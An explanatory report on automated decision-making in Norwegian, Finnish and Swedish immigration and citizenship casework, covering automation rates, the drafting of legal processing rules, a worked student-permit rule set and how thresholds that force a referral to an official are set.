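UDI's forecast of how many citizenship cases it could automate was far off. In its 2018 funding proposal, UDI calculated the savings at automation rates of 40 and 70 per cent, and relied on the higher figure because preliminary assessments suggested it was achievable. When A-2 Norge and Menon Economics later interviewed people involved in the project, it was unclear where the 70 per cent figure had come from. Some interviewees thought it had been an estimate of the maximum. Several said UDI had not looked closely enough at the available data or at how the conditions would work in practice.

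UDI lowered the target to 50 per cent and then to 30 per cent for the end of 2021. The monthly rate varied from 9 to 40 per cent between February 2020 and March 2022, and the overall rate was around 30 per cent by spring 2022. UDI therefore met the last target, but the evaluators suspected that it had adjusted the target to fit the results.

Automating only grants explains little of the shortfall. UDI granted 94 per cent of citizenship cases in 2020 and 95 per cent in 2021, so refusals accounted for five or six percentage points. Most of the remaining shortfall came from applicants who qualified for citizenship but whose cases the system could not decide by itself.

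Identity documents were one important reason why applications needed a caseworker. In some countries passports are hard to obtain or of poor quality, and a caseworker has to judge whether the applicant's identity is clear. Another reason was that UDI often lacked evidence of Norwegian language skills and knowledge of society in a form the system could read. Police certificates also caused problems because they may be no more than three months old. Applicants who ordered one when applying and then waited longer than that for an appointment arrived with an outdated document. During the pandemic the wait could exceed a year.

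These problems affected some nationalities more than others. Citizens of the other Nordic countries face fewer conditions, and some of them can become Norwegian by a simple notification, which UDI's system could approve on the day it arrived. The automation rate jumped from 17 to 29 per cent in January 2021 after UDI improved its rules, but it fell from autumn 2021, partly because fewer of these notifications came in. A monthly rate therefore depends on who applies as well as how good the system is, and the evaluators suggested separate forecasts for groups such as Nordic citizens.

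Some people at UDI still believed in the 70 per cent target in January 2020, when Norway began to allow dual citizenship. The project team knew the target was unrealistic, but several interviewees thought that the team's warnings had not reached management clearly enough, and that UDI was therefore late in planning for more staff.

UDI also misjudged the volume. The proposal assumed 15,000 to 20,000 cases a year, but about 51,000 people applied in 2021. Automating 70 per cent of the original volume would have produced 10,500 to 14,000 automated decisions a year. UDI made 19,000 in 2021, though it automated a far smaller share of cases. It delivered the promised saving of seven full-time positions, but the evaluators warned against taking comfort from a gain that depended so much on a change in the law.

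### Cases received and cases decided

UDI decided about 45,000 citizenship cases in 2021, of which 19,000 (42 per cent) were automated. The figure of around 30 per cent differs because it is a share of the cases UDI received, the basis UDI used for its target.

Suppose that 100 cases arrive in a year and the system grants 30 of them at once. Officials decide another 40, and the other 30 are still waiting at the end of the year. The automation rate is 30 per cent of the cases received, but 43 per cent of the 70 cases decided. If officials clear the backlog the following year, the second rate will fall even though the system works as before.

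UDI had such a backlog at the end of April 2022, when almost 28,000 cases it had received were waiting for a decision and most of these needed a caseworker. A rough calculation supports the lower rate. About 113,000 people applied between February 2020 and March 2022, and more than 20,000 of their cases had not yet reached UDI. The system had decided just over 25,000 cases by April or May, about 27 per cent of those that had reached UDI.

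For planning staff levels, the automated share of cases received is more useful than the automated share of cases decided, because it includes people who are still waiting. The share of cases decided leaves them out, so it rises as officials fall behind, even if the system decides no more cases.

### How conditions multiply

Part of the reason people overestimate automation rates is that each condition looks easy when considered separately. An application has to clear all of them. Suppose there are six conditions, that the system can clear each one in 82 per cent of applications, and that the results are independent, so that failing one condition makes an applicant no more or less likely to fail another. The share of applications that clear everything is then

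0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.30

or 30 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the system would have to clear each condition in about 94 per cent of applications, since 0.94 multiplied by itself in the same way gives 0.69. The share that fails each condition would have to fall from 18 per cent to 6 per cent. Perfecting a single condition helps much less. If the system cleared one of the six every time and the other five still at 82 per cent, the overall rate would be 37 per cent.

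The 82 per cent figure is only an illustration, but the number of conditions is realistic. The main rule in Norway's citizenship act has seven conditions, from having a clear identity to having no criminal penalty, and one of them refers to all the conditions for permanent residence.

Real conditions are rarely independent. Someone from a country with unreliable passports may also have trouble documenting other things. When the same people tend to fail several conditions, fewer files contain a problem and the share the system clears rises above 30 per cent. At the extreme, the same 18 per cent of applicants fail all six conditions and the system clears the other 82 per cent. If the problems are instead spread across as many people as possible, every application could contain at least one and the system would clear none. At 94 per cent per condition, the share can vary much less, since even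 the worst pattern of failures leaves about 64 per cent of applications clear.

The mix of applicants produces correlation too. Suppose the system clears each condition 97 per cent of the time for a fifth of applicants and 78 per cent of the time for everyone else. The average per condition is still about 82 per cent. But 83 per cent of the first group clear all six conditions, compared with 23 per cent of the others, and the overall rate is 35 per cent. If the first group shrinks to a twentieth of applicants, the overall rate drops to 26 per cent even though the rules haven't changed. This is probably why UDI's rate fell when fewer Nordic citizens applied.

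An agency can estimate the share of cases that meet every condition by checking a sample of old files against all the conditions together. Measuring the pass rate for each condition separately and multiplying the rates will give the wrong answer whenever the same applicants tend to fail several conditions.

### Collective protection for Ukrainians

Automation rates can be high when the law sets a simple and uniform test. Norway reached 90 per cent in first-time cases of collective protection, where UDI doesn't assess each person's need for protection as it would in an asylum case.

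The test had few parts. An adult needed an ordinary Ukrainian passport or identity card that had passed a check. They also had to state that they had left Ukraine after the war began, or up to 90 days earlier for an accepted reason, and that they had not committed crimes or taken part in war crimes. Children qualified through parents who had already received protection. If a test has three independent conditions, the system needs to confirm each one in about 97 per cent of applications to confirm all three in 90 per cent. This is easier when nearly everyone carries documents from the same country. UDI also added questions to the electronic form so that the answers were in a format the system could use.

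The system was slow to build, even though the law was simple. In spring 2022 UDI's management asked the automation team how long it would need, and the answer, three weeks, became the target. After three months the system was still not running. The developers had begun programming before anyone had mapped the conditions or the data. They needed more legal clarification than expected, waited for changes to other systems and spent time repairing a serious fault in the main case system. Even working out which address to send the decision to was complicated.

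Writing down the conditions also showed that officials had not fully settled what to accept in manual cases. The police checked registers that UDI had no legal authority to read, so UDI could not collect all the data automatically. When the team later prepared to automate permanent residence, it first worked with the officials responsible for those cases to map the conditions and the sources of data.

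Another team had built a software robot within days, which limited the harm from the delay. The robot opened cases and recorded decisions in the old case system, much as a caseworker would. It could handle fewer cases than the planned system and put more strain on the old one, but by early June 2022 the robot and the caseworkers had dealt with about 20,000 cases. According to EUAA (2025), the robot had made 87,000 decisions by February 2025. Some of these decisions were probably in cases that the new process also handled, since UDI planned to keep the robot for certain steps.

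The robot's success also weakened the case for finishing the larger system. UDI had lowered its planning figure for arrivals from 60,000 to 35,000, and A-2 Norge and Menon Economics calculated that perhaps 10,000 cases would be left when the system was ready. Saving an hour on each would save about six years of work for one person. The firms doubted that this would cover the cost if the system was used only once, but said that a large rise in arrivals would change the calculation.

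UDI registered around 35,000 applications in 2022, as planned, but then about 35,000 more in 2023 and 18,500 in 2024. It also had to extend the applicants' permits, which the evaluators' estimate had not included. UDI now extends them fully automatically, and the system orders the new residence cards without the holders having to do anything.

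## Writing the processing rules

Once an agency has chosen a case type, its lawyers and caseworkers have to turn the statute into processing rules. For each condition, they decide what the system will test, where it will find the answer and what it will do if the answer is missing. Many of these choices involve interpreting the law, even though the result looks like programming.

### From the statute to a condition tree

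UDI's specialists drew the law on citizenship as condition trees, which are diagrams that break a legal requirement into smaller questions. The main rule, section 7 of Norway's citizenship act, is a convenient place to start because it already lists its seven conditions, which applicants had to meet at the time of the decision as the act stood in 2022. Other sections hold the exceptions, and a tree has to bring them together. In simplified form it looks like this:

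```
RIGHT TO CITIZENSHIP: all of these
|-- clear identity
|-- aged 12 or over
|-- lives in Norway and will stay
|-- residence: one of these
|     |-- Nordic citizen: has lived in Norway for the past 2 years
|     |-- main rule: meets the conditions for permanent residence
|     |     AND has 8 years' residence in the past 11
|     |-- exception for income, arrival before 18 or a Norwegian partner:
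|           meets the conditions for permanent residence
|           AND the terms of that exception
|-- Norwegian language and knowledge of society
|-- no criminal penalty, or waiting period completed
|-- no national interest or foreign policy reason against it
```

An applicant must satisfy every main branch but only one of the routes under residence. The system should therefore identify which route applies before it counts any years.

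Most of these lines need their own smaller decision tree. To check the eight-year requirement, the system has to find the applicant's permits, leave out those granted for less than a year, add time spent waiting for a decision on an application, and count only what falls within the past eleven years. The system also needs a source for the date used in each step.

The last branch, clearance from the police security service, comes from the paragraph below the numbered list. UDI gave it little attention in its first plans, and A-2 Norge and Menon Economics report that the project team discovered only along the way that it needed this clearance. The step now holds up most cases for weeks.

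Drawing the trees was useful even apart from automation. Several people told the evaluators that UDI had lacked a good overview of its own rules, which turned out to be more complex than expected. New caseworkers also found the law easier to learn from the trees.

UDI had hoped to write the rules in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard that sets out decisions as tables a computer can run. But full use of DMN was too complicated for the legal specialists, and the chosen software supported only part of it. The specialists instead drew the trees in an ordinary diagram program and explained the rules in prose, and developers then wrote some of them directly into the program code. Each of these coded rules exists as statute, prose and code, and specialists who can't read code need help to check it against the prose. Some people at UDI also worried that hard-coded rules would take a lot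 of work to maintain, and that copies of one rule in several systems would become inconsistent.

Finnish law requires an authority to document its processing rules clearly and comprehensively and to record who is responsible for what, according to Kela's *Opiskelijan asumistuen automaattinen lakkauttaminen*, a deployment decision on student housing allowance.

### Where the answers come from

UDI's citizenship system uses the immigration database, the applicant's answers on the form, a checklist from the police or the embassy, the population register and electronic test results from Kompetanse Norge, the national skills agency. The evaluation also lists the tax administration as a source, but elsewhere describes it as the supplier of the population register data. The system would also need income figures to apply the exception for applicants with sufficient income.

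The table pairs each condition with the sources most likely to settle it. The pairing is partly inferred from what each source contains.

| Condition | Likely source | When an official is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear identity | Checklist, immigration database | A document is missing or doubtful |
| Aged 12 or over | Population register | The sources give different dates of birth |
| Lives in Norway and will stay | Population register, applicant's declaration | The address and the declaration conflict |
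| Conditions for permanent residence | Immigration database | The permit history leaves a condition open |
| Eight years in the past eleven | Immigration database | The total is too short and no coded exception fits |
| Language and knowledge of society | Test results, school grades declared on the form | No pass is on record |
| No penalty, or waiting period completed | Police certificate, applicant's declaration | The certificate is out of date or has an entry |

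A test result from the body that held the test is better evidence than a declaration, which is only the applicant's word. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a declaration is enough. No register can confirm that someone will stay in Norway, for example, so a system can do little more than combine a current address with a statement of intent.

Gaps and errors in old records can also limit how many cases a rule can cover. One informant told the evaluators that the quality of registrations made during the 2015 refugee crisis still affected how many Syrian citizenship cases UDI could automate. Developers can't fix these problems in the rule, because the records were made years before anyone planned to use them for automation.

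UDI could improve the data it collected from then on. It added questions to the application form, such as whether the applicant had changed their name. It also introduced the checklist, which changed the work of police and embassy staff more than the new questions did. They had always checked identity and documents, but without having to record each step, and practice varied between offices. Now they must complete every item before forwarding a case, and UDI returns cases that do not meet its requirements.

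The checklist gave UDI structured answers, but it moved some work to agencies that gained little from it. Police and foreign ministry staff feared more work without more money, and many resisted at first. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics concluded that the extra work was smaller than feared and that the quality of the checks had probably risen. Informants said staff paid more attention to each check when they had to tick a box. That is plausible, but people can also tick boxes from habit, and the evaluation did not measure how often the ticks were correct.

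### Why a rule should not end in "not met"

Data may fail a rule's test because the applicant doesn't meet the condition, the applicant qualifies under an exception that nobody has coded, a document is missing, or a register is wrong. The test alone can't distinguish between these reasons, so a failed test should produce the outcome "for an official" rather than "not met".

Finnish law does not allow Migri's automated system to refuse anyone. Other Finnish authorities can automate refusals where applicants have a right to rectification. Kela, for example, decided to end students' housing allowance automatically after a change in the law took effect on 1 August 2025. Such a change may leave little to investigate in each case, but an immigration condition with several exceptions leaves much more. Even a lawful automatic refusal would depend on the register being accurate.

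The system should still record why it sent the case to an official. The official needs to search for the result if the reason is "no test result found", but decide whether an exception applies if it is "test result below the pass mark".

The opposite mistake, counting missing data as "met", is easier to make. Many conditions require that something is absent, such as an earlier removal decision. A search that finds no such decision may return an empty field, but so may a search that fails because the database is down, and a carelessly written rule will treat both results as "met". The rule should require confirmation that the search ran.

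Agencies sometimes deliberately treat a missing reply as an answer. If the Norwegian security service does not reply about a citizenship applicant by the deadline, UDI assumes the service has no objection. This lets cases proceed, but UDI cannot tell from the missing reply alone whether the service has cleared the applicant or fallen behind.

### A worked rule set for a first student permit

The rules below are a simplified example based on the student permit criteria that the Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) has applied since 3 June 2026. Migri's own rules must cover far more detail. Names in capitals stand for values that the agency stores separately, so staff can update an amount without rewriting the rule.

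```
RULE SET: first residence permit for studies
IN FORCE: for decisions made on or after 3 June 2026

The system waits until the applicant has paid the fee and proved their identity. It then runs all nine rules and records each one as "MET" or "FOR AN OFFICIAL". If the data for a rule are missing, it records "FOR AN OFFICIAL: missing data".

1 ROUTE      first study permit, requested online and from abroad,
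             on or after 19 October 2023
2 STUDIES    degree student at a university or a university of
             applied sciences, OR exchange student at a Finnish
             institution
3 MOBILITY   no EU mobility programme during the permit
4 FAMILY     no family member applying at the same time
5 HISTORY    no non-disclosure order
             AND no application for or grant of international protection
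             AND no earlier removal decision
6 LENGTH     MONTHS_REQUESTED is no more than TARGET_STUDY_MONTHS
7 FUNDS      six months of bank statements attached
             AND FUNDS_SHOWN is at least FUNDS_REQUIRED
8 OTHER      the system or an official has marked every remaining
             permit condition as met
9 REGISTERS  an official has assessed and cleared the register checks

IF all nine are MET: grant the permit for MONTHS_REQUESTED
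                     and state that the decision is automated.
OTHERWISE:           send the case to an official with every reason.
```

Three invented students apply, and all have paid and proved their identity.

| | Asha | Bruno | Carmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | Master's degree at a university | Bachelor's degree at a university of applied sciences | Exchange outside EU programmes |
| Target study time | 24 months | 42 months | 5 months |
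| Permit requested | 24 months | 48 months | 5 months |
| Bank statements | Six months, enough funds | Six months, enough funds | Four months |
| Rules 1–5, 8 and 9 | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Granted | For an official: rule 6 | For an official: rule 7, missing data |

Asha meets all nine rules, so the system grants the permit.

Bruno's file is complete, and the system can determine that 48 months is more than 42. Bruno may have typed the wrong number or have a reason for wanting the extra six months. An official can find out and grant a shorter permit if the reason is not good enough.

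Carmen may have enough money, but the system can't complete the test without the last two months of statements, so an official has to ask for them. If the system had recorded only "funds: not met", the official might have started by considering a refusal.

The rule set runs all nine rules even after one has failed. If Bruno had also left out a bank statement, a system that stopped at rule 6 would have shown the official only one of the two problems. The official might then have decided the length of the permit before finding out that a document was missing.

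No rule grants a shorter permit when an applicant asks for one that is too long. It would be easy to add a rule that cut Bruno's request to 42 months, but that would be a partial grant, which Migri cannot automate.

### Vague terms, exceptions and rules that interact

Rule 6 is simple because it no longer includes the vague word "clearly". An earlier English version of the Finnish Immigration Service's criteria excluded anyone whose requested period "clearly exceeds the target schedule" for the degree, which a programmer can't code without a number. The Swedish-language version in force since June 2026 treats any period longer than the target as too long, which a computer can test. Translation may explain part of the difference.

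The newer wording also shows a useful technique. The rule writer identifies the part of the range that nobody would question, has the system mark the requirement as met there, and leaves the rest to officials. A student who asks for one month too many is referred to an official, who can still decide that the excess is trivial. The vague standard remains in force for these students, and the rule determines only who applies it.

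Other terms cannot be handled this way because the data do not exist. Norway's eight-year rule counts some permits that UDI granted for less than a year but would otherwise have granted for at least a year. A register contains the permit's actual length, but not necessarily the length it would otherwise have had. Unless someone recorded why UDI granted the shorter period, an official has to work out the reason.

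Each exception can become a branch of the decision tree or a reason to refer the case to an official. Coding it as a branch makes sense if many applicants use it and the data are available. UDI's staff told the evaluators that they had not automated parts they were unsure about. This reduces the number of automated decisions, but in a system that can only grant applications, referring too many cases is safer than automating too many, because an official still examines the referred cases.

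Rules can also affect each other through dates. For example, the three-month limit on Norwegian police certificates can run out during the wait of up to seven weeks for the security service. A certificate that was two months old at the appointment could be out of date when the system decides, so the rule has to specify which of the two dates counts. Waiting can also help applicants, because the citizenship conditions apply at the time of the decision and someone a few weeks short of eight years may qualify before their turn comes. The system therefore has to rerun the rules on current data just before it decides.

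Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl and colleagues (2026), in *Pålitelig og tillitsverdig digital velferdsforvaltning*, found similar problems at Nav, Norway's welfare agency. They interviewed staff and observed two groups building systems for benefits and pensions, and concluded that turning law into code was harder than people had assumed. The groups had to decide how far they could code discretionary terms, and what to do when the agency's established practice differed from their reading of the law.

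Basic legal questions often fell to product teams far down in the organisation, which had deadlines to meet and no common method for deciding which questions to ask or when to refer them upwards. The teams developed and adjusted software in cycles of one to four weeks, whereas legal method requires an agency to establish what the law means before the system goes live. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues doubt that the two approaches can merge, and argue that legal method must take priority when they conflict.

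The study concerns welfare benefits, but an immigration agency has at least as much reason to record who chose an interpretation. If a team misreads a condition when writing a rule, the mistake affects every file the rule is applied to until someone notices, rather than just one caseworker's files.

### Rewriting the law so that a computer can apply it

An agency can also ask the legislature to remove the vague term from the statute. *Nye systemer, gamle prinsipper* (2025), the annual speech of the Norwegian Bar Association (Advokatforeningen), gives an example from sick pay. Employees on sick leave could once stay outside the European Economic Area "for a limited period" without losing their benefit. The limit is now four weeks within a twelve-month period.

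Even with this wording, someone has to decide whether the day of departure counts, and whether the twelve months follow the calendar or run back from each day abroad. But an agency can answer these questions once for everybody.

In a circular, the Norwegian government tells state bodies to review their regulations and remove obstacles to digitalisation. Norway's digitalisation directorate recommends detailed rules that avoid discretion.

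There is a good case for precise rules. If a rule sets a number of days, a person on sick leave can count them before booking a trip, while the meaning of "a limited period" might become clear only after an official has ruled on it. Precise rules also give two people with the same facts the same answer, whichever office handles the case. UDI has argued that rules suited to automation are also easier to explain to applicants and caseworkers. The Bar Association itself accepts that clear rules may be best where people have rights against the state, such as social security or housing support.

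The association's objection concerns cases where the law deliberately leaves room for a reasonable answer. Nordic statutes often use standards such as "substantial delay" so that whoever applies them can take account of the circumstances. Someone whose return flight is cancelled on day 28 might well have kept their sick pay under the old wording, but the new limit has no obvious room for this. The speech attributes the change to the wish to digitalise. The association wants technology to be adapted to the law, rather than the reverse.

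Norway's parliamentary ombudsman found that Speil, the system that the welfare agency Nav uses to handle two million sick pay applications a year, made some calculations that conflicted with the statute, so people could receive too much or too little. The ombudsman added that if Nav could not comply with the law, the law would have to change. Advokatforeningen, the Norwegian bar association, asked whether this was how things should work. Changing the law openly is better than using a system that conflicts with it, but an agency that expects such a change has less reason to fix its software.

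Agencies whose automated systems only grant applications have less reason to replace a vague condition with a fixed limit, because they can already code the clear part of the condition and leave the rest to officials, as the Finnish rule on permit length does. A fixed limit would save officials some time on the remaining files but would disadvantage applicants just beyond it. It makes more sense where officials have been applying different limits to the same words, because it would make decisions more consistent for applicants whether or not a computer is involved.

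Norway's new Public Administration Act requires agencies to document and publish the legal content of their systems, including how the systems handle discretionary assessments. Lawyers could then compare a rule with the statute before a client loses a case.

### Versions and dates

The Finnish Immigration Service applies the processing rules in force when it makes the decision, not when the person applied. Suppose Asha had applied on 20 May 2026 and chosen Swedish as the language of contact. Until 2 June the published criteria excluded such applicants, so an official would have had to make the decision. The list that took effect on 3 June dropped this exclusion, so the system could have granted the permit from that day. Bruno would have failed two rules under the earlier list, because it did not cover degree students at universities of applied sciences.

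Changing the processing rules affects who decides but not the legal conditions for the permit, so applying new rules to old applications is fairly harmless. When the statute changes, however, the new act may keep the old conditions for applications already submitted. The system then needs both sets of conditions and has to choose between them by the date of application.

The student rules already use two dates in this way. The decision date determines which version applies, but only applications submitted on or after 19 October 2023 qualify.

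The dates of successive versions have to leave no gaps or overlaps. The Finnish Immigration Service's list gives 23 May 2024 as both the last day of the first student version and the first day of the second, so it does not show which rules applied that day. Later changes avoid this overlap. For example, the agency ended one version of the rules for renewing residence cards on 14 December 2025 and started the next on 15 December.

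To reconstruct a decision later, an agency needs the data as well as the rules. UDI's citizenship system stores the information it used, its assessment of the conditions and the resulting decision as separate linked records. When new information arrives, the system creates a new version with its own copy of the data instead of overwriting the old one. This takes more storage, but a caseworker can see what information the system had at each assessment. If the agency also records which version of the rules ran, it can repeat the assessment and find out whether a mistake came from the data or from the rules.

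### The Norwegian revision of January 2021

A-2 Norge and Menon Economics report, from information supplied to them, that UDI's automation rate rose from 17 to 29 per cent. They do not list the rule changes that came before the rise. The rise suggests that rules can matter a great deal, but several checks are needed before calling it an improvement.

The mix of applicants is the first thing to examine. Suppose the system could grant 80 per cent of notifications from Nordic citizens and 10 per cent of all other cases. If Nordic notifications made up a tenth of cases, the overall rate would be 17 per cent. If they rose to 27 per cent, the overall rate would reach 29 per cent under the same rules. These shares are invented, and UDI did change its rules, but the example shows how much of such a jump the mix could explain.

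Timing can also distort the comparison. When UDI changes its rules, the system can grant cases that have already been waiting, sometimes for months. In its monthly figures, UDI counts each case in the month it arrived, so the rate for an earlier month can rise long afterwards. A fair comparison gives both groups of cases the same amount of time.

Running the old and new rules on the same set of files would deal with both problems. It would also identify the cases that only the new rules grant, which matter most. If the mix of cases had stayed the same, these would account for 12 of the 29 percentage points, or about 41 of every 100 automated decisions.

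Those cases need a legal check, because a rule change can raise the rate for good or bad reasons. UDI might have found a better source for a fact that officials used to look up, or it might have accepted weaker evidence. In the summer of 2021, UDI checked a sample of automated decisions for grants that should have been refusals and found none. That is reassuring, but the evaluation does not give the sample size or say how many of the cases depended on the new rules. It could not determine whether decisions had become better or worse.

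## Setting the thresholds that force a referral

A trigger is anything that makes the system refer a case, however strong the rest of the file is. It can be a threshold, such as a maximum permit length, or a fact about the applicant, such as a past asylum claim. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, writes its triggers into the processing rules, so a case outside the limits always goes to a person, according to its *Opiskelijan asumistuen automaattinen lakkauttaminen 1.8.2025 voimaan tulleen lainmuutoksen nojalla* (2025).

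### What the triggers rest on

Migri publishes its referral triggers for each case type. UDI's guidance for citizenship applicants doesn't list any, but the evaluation of UDI's system describes several. Some triggers exist because the law requires a referral, others because certain cases carry more risk, and a few only because the system can't yet handle a particular task. Migri rarely gives its reasons, so the last column below is partly inference.

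| Kind | Trigger | Where it applies | Probably rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | Under 18, or under 16 for EU citizens who study | Finland: citizenship, researchers, EU registration | Risk, and children's rights |
| Numeric limit | Permit period longer than the target study time | Finland: students | Law: a shorter permit would be a partial grant |
| Numeric limit | Any gap between research contracts | Finland: researchers | Law: the gap may call for judgment |
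| Numeric limit | Police certificate over three months old | Norway: citizenship | Law: a requirement for the evidence |
| Status | Past asylum claim or grant of protection | Finland: students, researchers | Risk |
| Status | Earlier removal decision | Finland: students, researchers | Risk, perhaps also law |
| Status | Non-disclosure order | Finland: every automated case type | Risk to the applicant, and the system |
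| Case structure | Relatives or co-applicants in the same case | Finland: every type except card renewals | Law: there may be another party |
| Missing information | No attachment, or a question for another authority | Finland and Norway | The system and its data |
| Practical limit | Swedish as the language of contact | Finland: students, until 2 June 2026 | The system |

One way to classify a trigger is by what would have to change before the agency could drop it. Migri could not let its system shorten a student's permit without a new statute on remedies. It needed no new statute to drop the Swedish-language trigger for students, so that trigger must have come from the system rather than the law.

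The Finnish Immigration Service's *Residence permits for students and researchers*, which gives the criteria as they stood before June 2026, lists the language exclusion for students but not for researchers, whose scheme began in March 2025. The citizenship criteria, in use since May 2024, do not mention it either. The agency could apparently issue automated decisions in Swedish in some case types two years before it did so for students. Swedish is one of Finland's two national languages, so these students lost the faster track by choosing a language that the state must offer.

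The Finnish Immigration Service's published lists for citizenship, card renewal and EU registration do not include the asylum trigger, so the law does not seem to rule out automation because of a past asylum claim. The trigger more likely exists to reduce risk, because the old file may contain statements about identity or family that an official should compare with the new application. A removal decision can also matter legally if it came with an entry ban.

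Every Finnish list includes the non-disclosure order, which restricts access to the addresses of people whose safety is under threat. The main danger to them is probably a letter or register entry that reveals where they live, which would matter much more than a wrongly granted permit.

### Weighing a wrong grant against a review

Where the law leaves a choice, an agency can set a limit by comparing two costs. Let *p* be the chance that an automatic grant would be wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong grant and *C* the cost of a review, including the delay. The agency should refer the case when

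*p* × *L* > *C*

which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. Suppose that a wrong grant costs 5,000 euros and a review costs 60. The limit is then 60 / 5,000, or 1.2 per cent. In a group of 1,000 cases with exactly that error rate, automatic grants would produce 12 mistakes costing 60,000 euros, and reviewing all 1,000 cases would cost the same. Above 1.2 per cent the review is worth its cost.

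These amounts are invented. Say that the 60 euros consist of 40 for the official's time and 20 for ten days of delay at two euros a day. The limit moves as follows:

| Cost of a wrong grant | Cost of a review | Refer when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €60 (10 days' delay) | 1.2% |
| €5,000 | €240 (100 days' delay) | 4.8% |
| €20,000 | €60 (10 days' delay) | 0.3% |
| €20,000 | €240 (100 days' delay) | 1.2% |

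The limit depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so an agency that is unsure of both may still be able to defend the limit it sets. All else being equal, an agency with a long backlog should refer fewer cases than one without. In practice, a backlog often coincides with public worry about mistakes, which pushes the limit towards more referrals.

The official's time is the easiest part to estimate. A-2 Norge and Menon Economics report that UDI's 2018 proposal put a year of staff time at 833,172 kroner. Citizenship cases took at most two hours on average. Assuming 1,700 working hours in a year, two hours would cost just under 1,000 kroner, or about 100 euros at the exchange rate of the time. An official who only has to settle one condition would need less time.

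The cost of delay is harder to estimate, because a referral also holds up other people. Suppose a referred case takes an hour, ten officials share the queue and 5,000 applicants are waiting behind it. Each applicant waits six minutes longer, which adds up to 500 hours, or about 62 working days. At two euros a day, this delay costs 125 euros, three times the cost of the official's time in the example. An agency that counts only the referred applicant's own delay will set its limit too low and refer too many cases.

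The formula also assumes that officials catch every wrong grant sent to them. If they catch only half, the benefit of a review halves and the limit doubles to 2.4 per cent. A trigger wastes officials' time at almost any error rate if it sends them files they can't assess any better than the system does.

To turn this into a numeric limit, the agency needs to know how the chance of error varies with the quantity it is limiting. For example, if 0.2 per cent of applicants acquire a disqualifying entry each month, a six-month-old police certificate has a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong. Six months is then the limit if a wrong grant costs 5,000 euros, and three months if it costs 10,000. The agency needs the error rate among cases close to the limit for this calculation, rather than the average for the whole case type.

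Small error rates are also hard to measure. An agency that rechecks 250 automatic grants and finds no mistakes can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1.2 per cent. It cannot learn the rate from referred cases either, because those differ from the cases the system grants.

Norway's three-month limit on certificates may soon disappear for another reason. UDI already asks the police for updated information before it processes an application, so an outdated certificate can delay a case while adding little to what officials would learn anyway. In June 2026, Norway's labour and inclusion ministry (Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet) proposed abolishing the certificate. Under its *Forslag til endringer i statsborgerloven og statsborgerforskriften (forenkling, harmonisering og automatisering)* (2026), UDI would normally fetch the information itself, once, shortly before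 the decision.

This would spare applicants an errand and remove one trigger for referral, but the ministry expects it to create more work for the police districts. At present, a robot at UDI sends each request, a police employee types it into another system, and the answer comes back by encrypted email.

### Why rights do not fit into the formula

In Finland, a case that requires discretion has to go to an official even if the agency is 99.9 per cent sure of the outcome. Under the Norwegian exception for outcomes beyond dispute, according to Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet, the facts and the predefined criteria must settle the outcome in line with the law, instructions or UDI's practice. A high probability is not enough there either. If officials grant 999 of 1,000 similar cases, the criteria still have to identify the one they don't grant.

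Adding up costs also hides who bears them. The state and the public bear most of the cost of a wrong grant, while the applicant bears most of the cost of delay, so the formula can justify a long wait for someone who has done nothing wrong by a small saving for the state. The problem is worse if the agency values delay by lost earnings, because the formula would then assign the lowest cost to delaying the poorest applicants.

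The formula can also conflict with equal treatment. If wrong grants are more common among applicants from one country, it leads the agency to refer all of them, including the great majority whose applications are sound. Norwegian administrative law prohibits unjustified differential treatment, and Sivilombudet's *Veiledningshefte Digital forvaltning* (2024), the parliamentary ombudsman's guide to digital administration, calls for agencies to build such safeguards into their systems from the start. An agency can sometimes justify treating groups differently, but not by a favourable cost calculation alone. Sorting applications into tiers by nationality raises the same issue.

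A sensible order is therefore to apply the legal triggers first, use the cost rule for the remaining cases, and then check which applicants the resulting thresholds affect. Without the cost rule, an agency tends to add a trigger after every embarrassing mistake without considering how the extra reviews affect everyone else.

### Cases on either side of a limit

Any fixed limit separates people who are nearly alike, such as students who request 24 and 25 months for the same two-year degree. The trigger for researchers has no tolerance, because the Finnish Immigration Service allows no gap between hosting agreements, the contracts under which research organisations take on researchers. Read literally, this would exclude someone whose agreement ended on Friday 29 May 2026 and whose next one began on Monday 1 June.

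If an automated system can only grant permits, crossing the limit delays the applicant's decision but does not itself lead to a refusal. The delay may be tolerable when officials are quick. In 2026, about 61 per cent of applicants for a first student permit got a decision within 30 days, according to the Finnish Immigration Service. The others waited longer, and their courses may have started in the meantime.

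If officials grant nearly every case just beyond a limit without asking the applicant for anything, the limit is probably badly placed. The agency can then move it, if the law allows, or write a more precise rule. For example, a rule for researchers might ignore gaps that contain only a weekend or public holiday. The agency would need a legal view that such gaps never matter, and it should record that view.

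A limit that decides whether someone has a right is much harsher than one that decides who handles the case. Norway has proposed replacing the second kind with the first for people who were born Norwegian but grew up abroad. They can lose their citizenship at 22 unless they apply to keep it and have a sufficient connection to the country. Six months in Norway before that age now counts as sufficient, and officials assess people with shorter stays individually. The ministry wants a fixed test that a computer can apply, which would require a year of registered residence, either in one stretch or in two of at least six months each.

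Under the current rule, someone with five months in Norway can ask an official to consider the circumstances, and someone with eleven months meets the limit. Both would fail the new test. The ministry says it intends to tighten the rule as well as automate it. Even then, checking the register would not be enough, because the person must also actually have lived in Norway.

### Triggers that catch nearly everyone or no one

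A trigger that is reasonable for a few doubtful cases can become very expensive when it applies to every case. Sweden's stricter identity checks for citizenship are an example, although officials carry them out without any automated decision.

On 20 March 2025 the head of the Swedish Migration Agency ordered closer examination of identity documents in every open citizenship case, including those that had begun before the order. About 100,000 cases were open when a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, Mari Andersson, inspected the citizenship units in Norrköping on 2 and 3 June 2026. Riksdagens ombudsmän's *Inspektion av Migrationsverket, region Syd, medborgarskapsenheterna i Norrköping* (2026) describes applicants who had waited more than three years, and in some cases over four, when the agency asked for their documents. Some had already had the same documents checked once.

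The checks have three levels. Caseworkers and certified examiners in Norrköping handle the lower two, and difficult documents go to a central verification unit. In 2025, documents often waited in Norrköping for more than a month before anyone looked at them. By early 2026, the agency had largely cleared that queue and often met its aim of examining and returning simple documents on the day they arrived.

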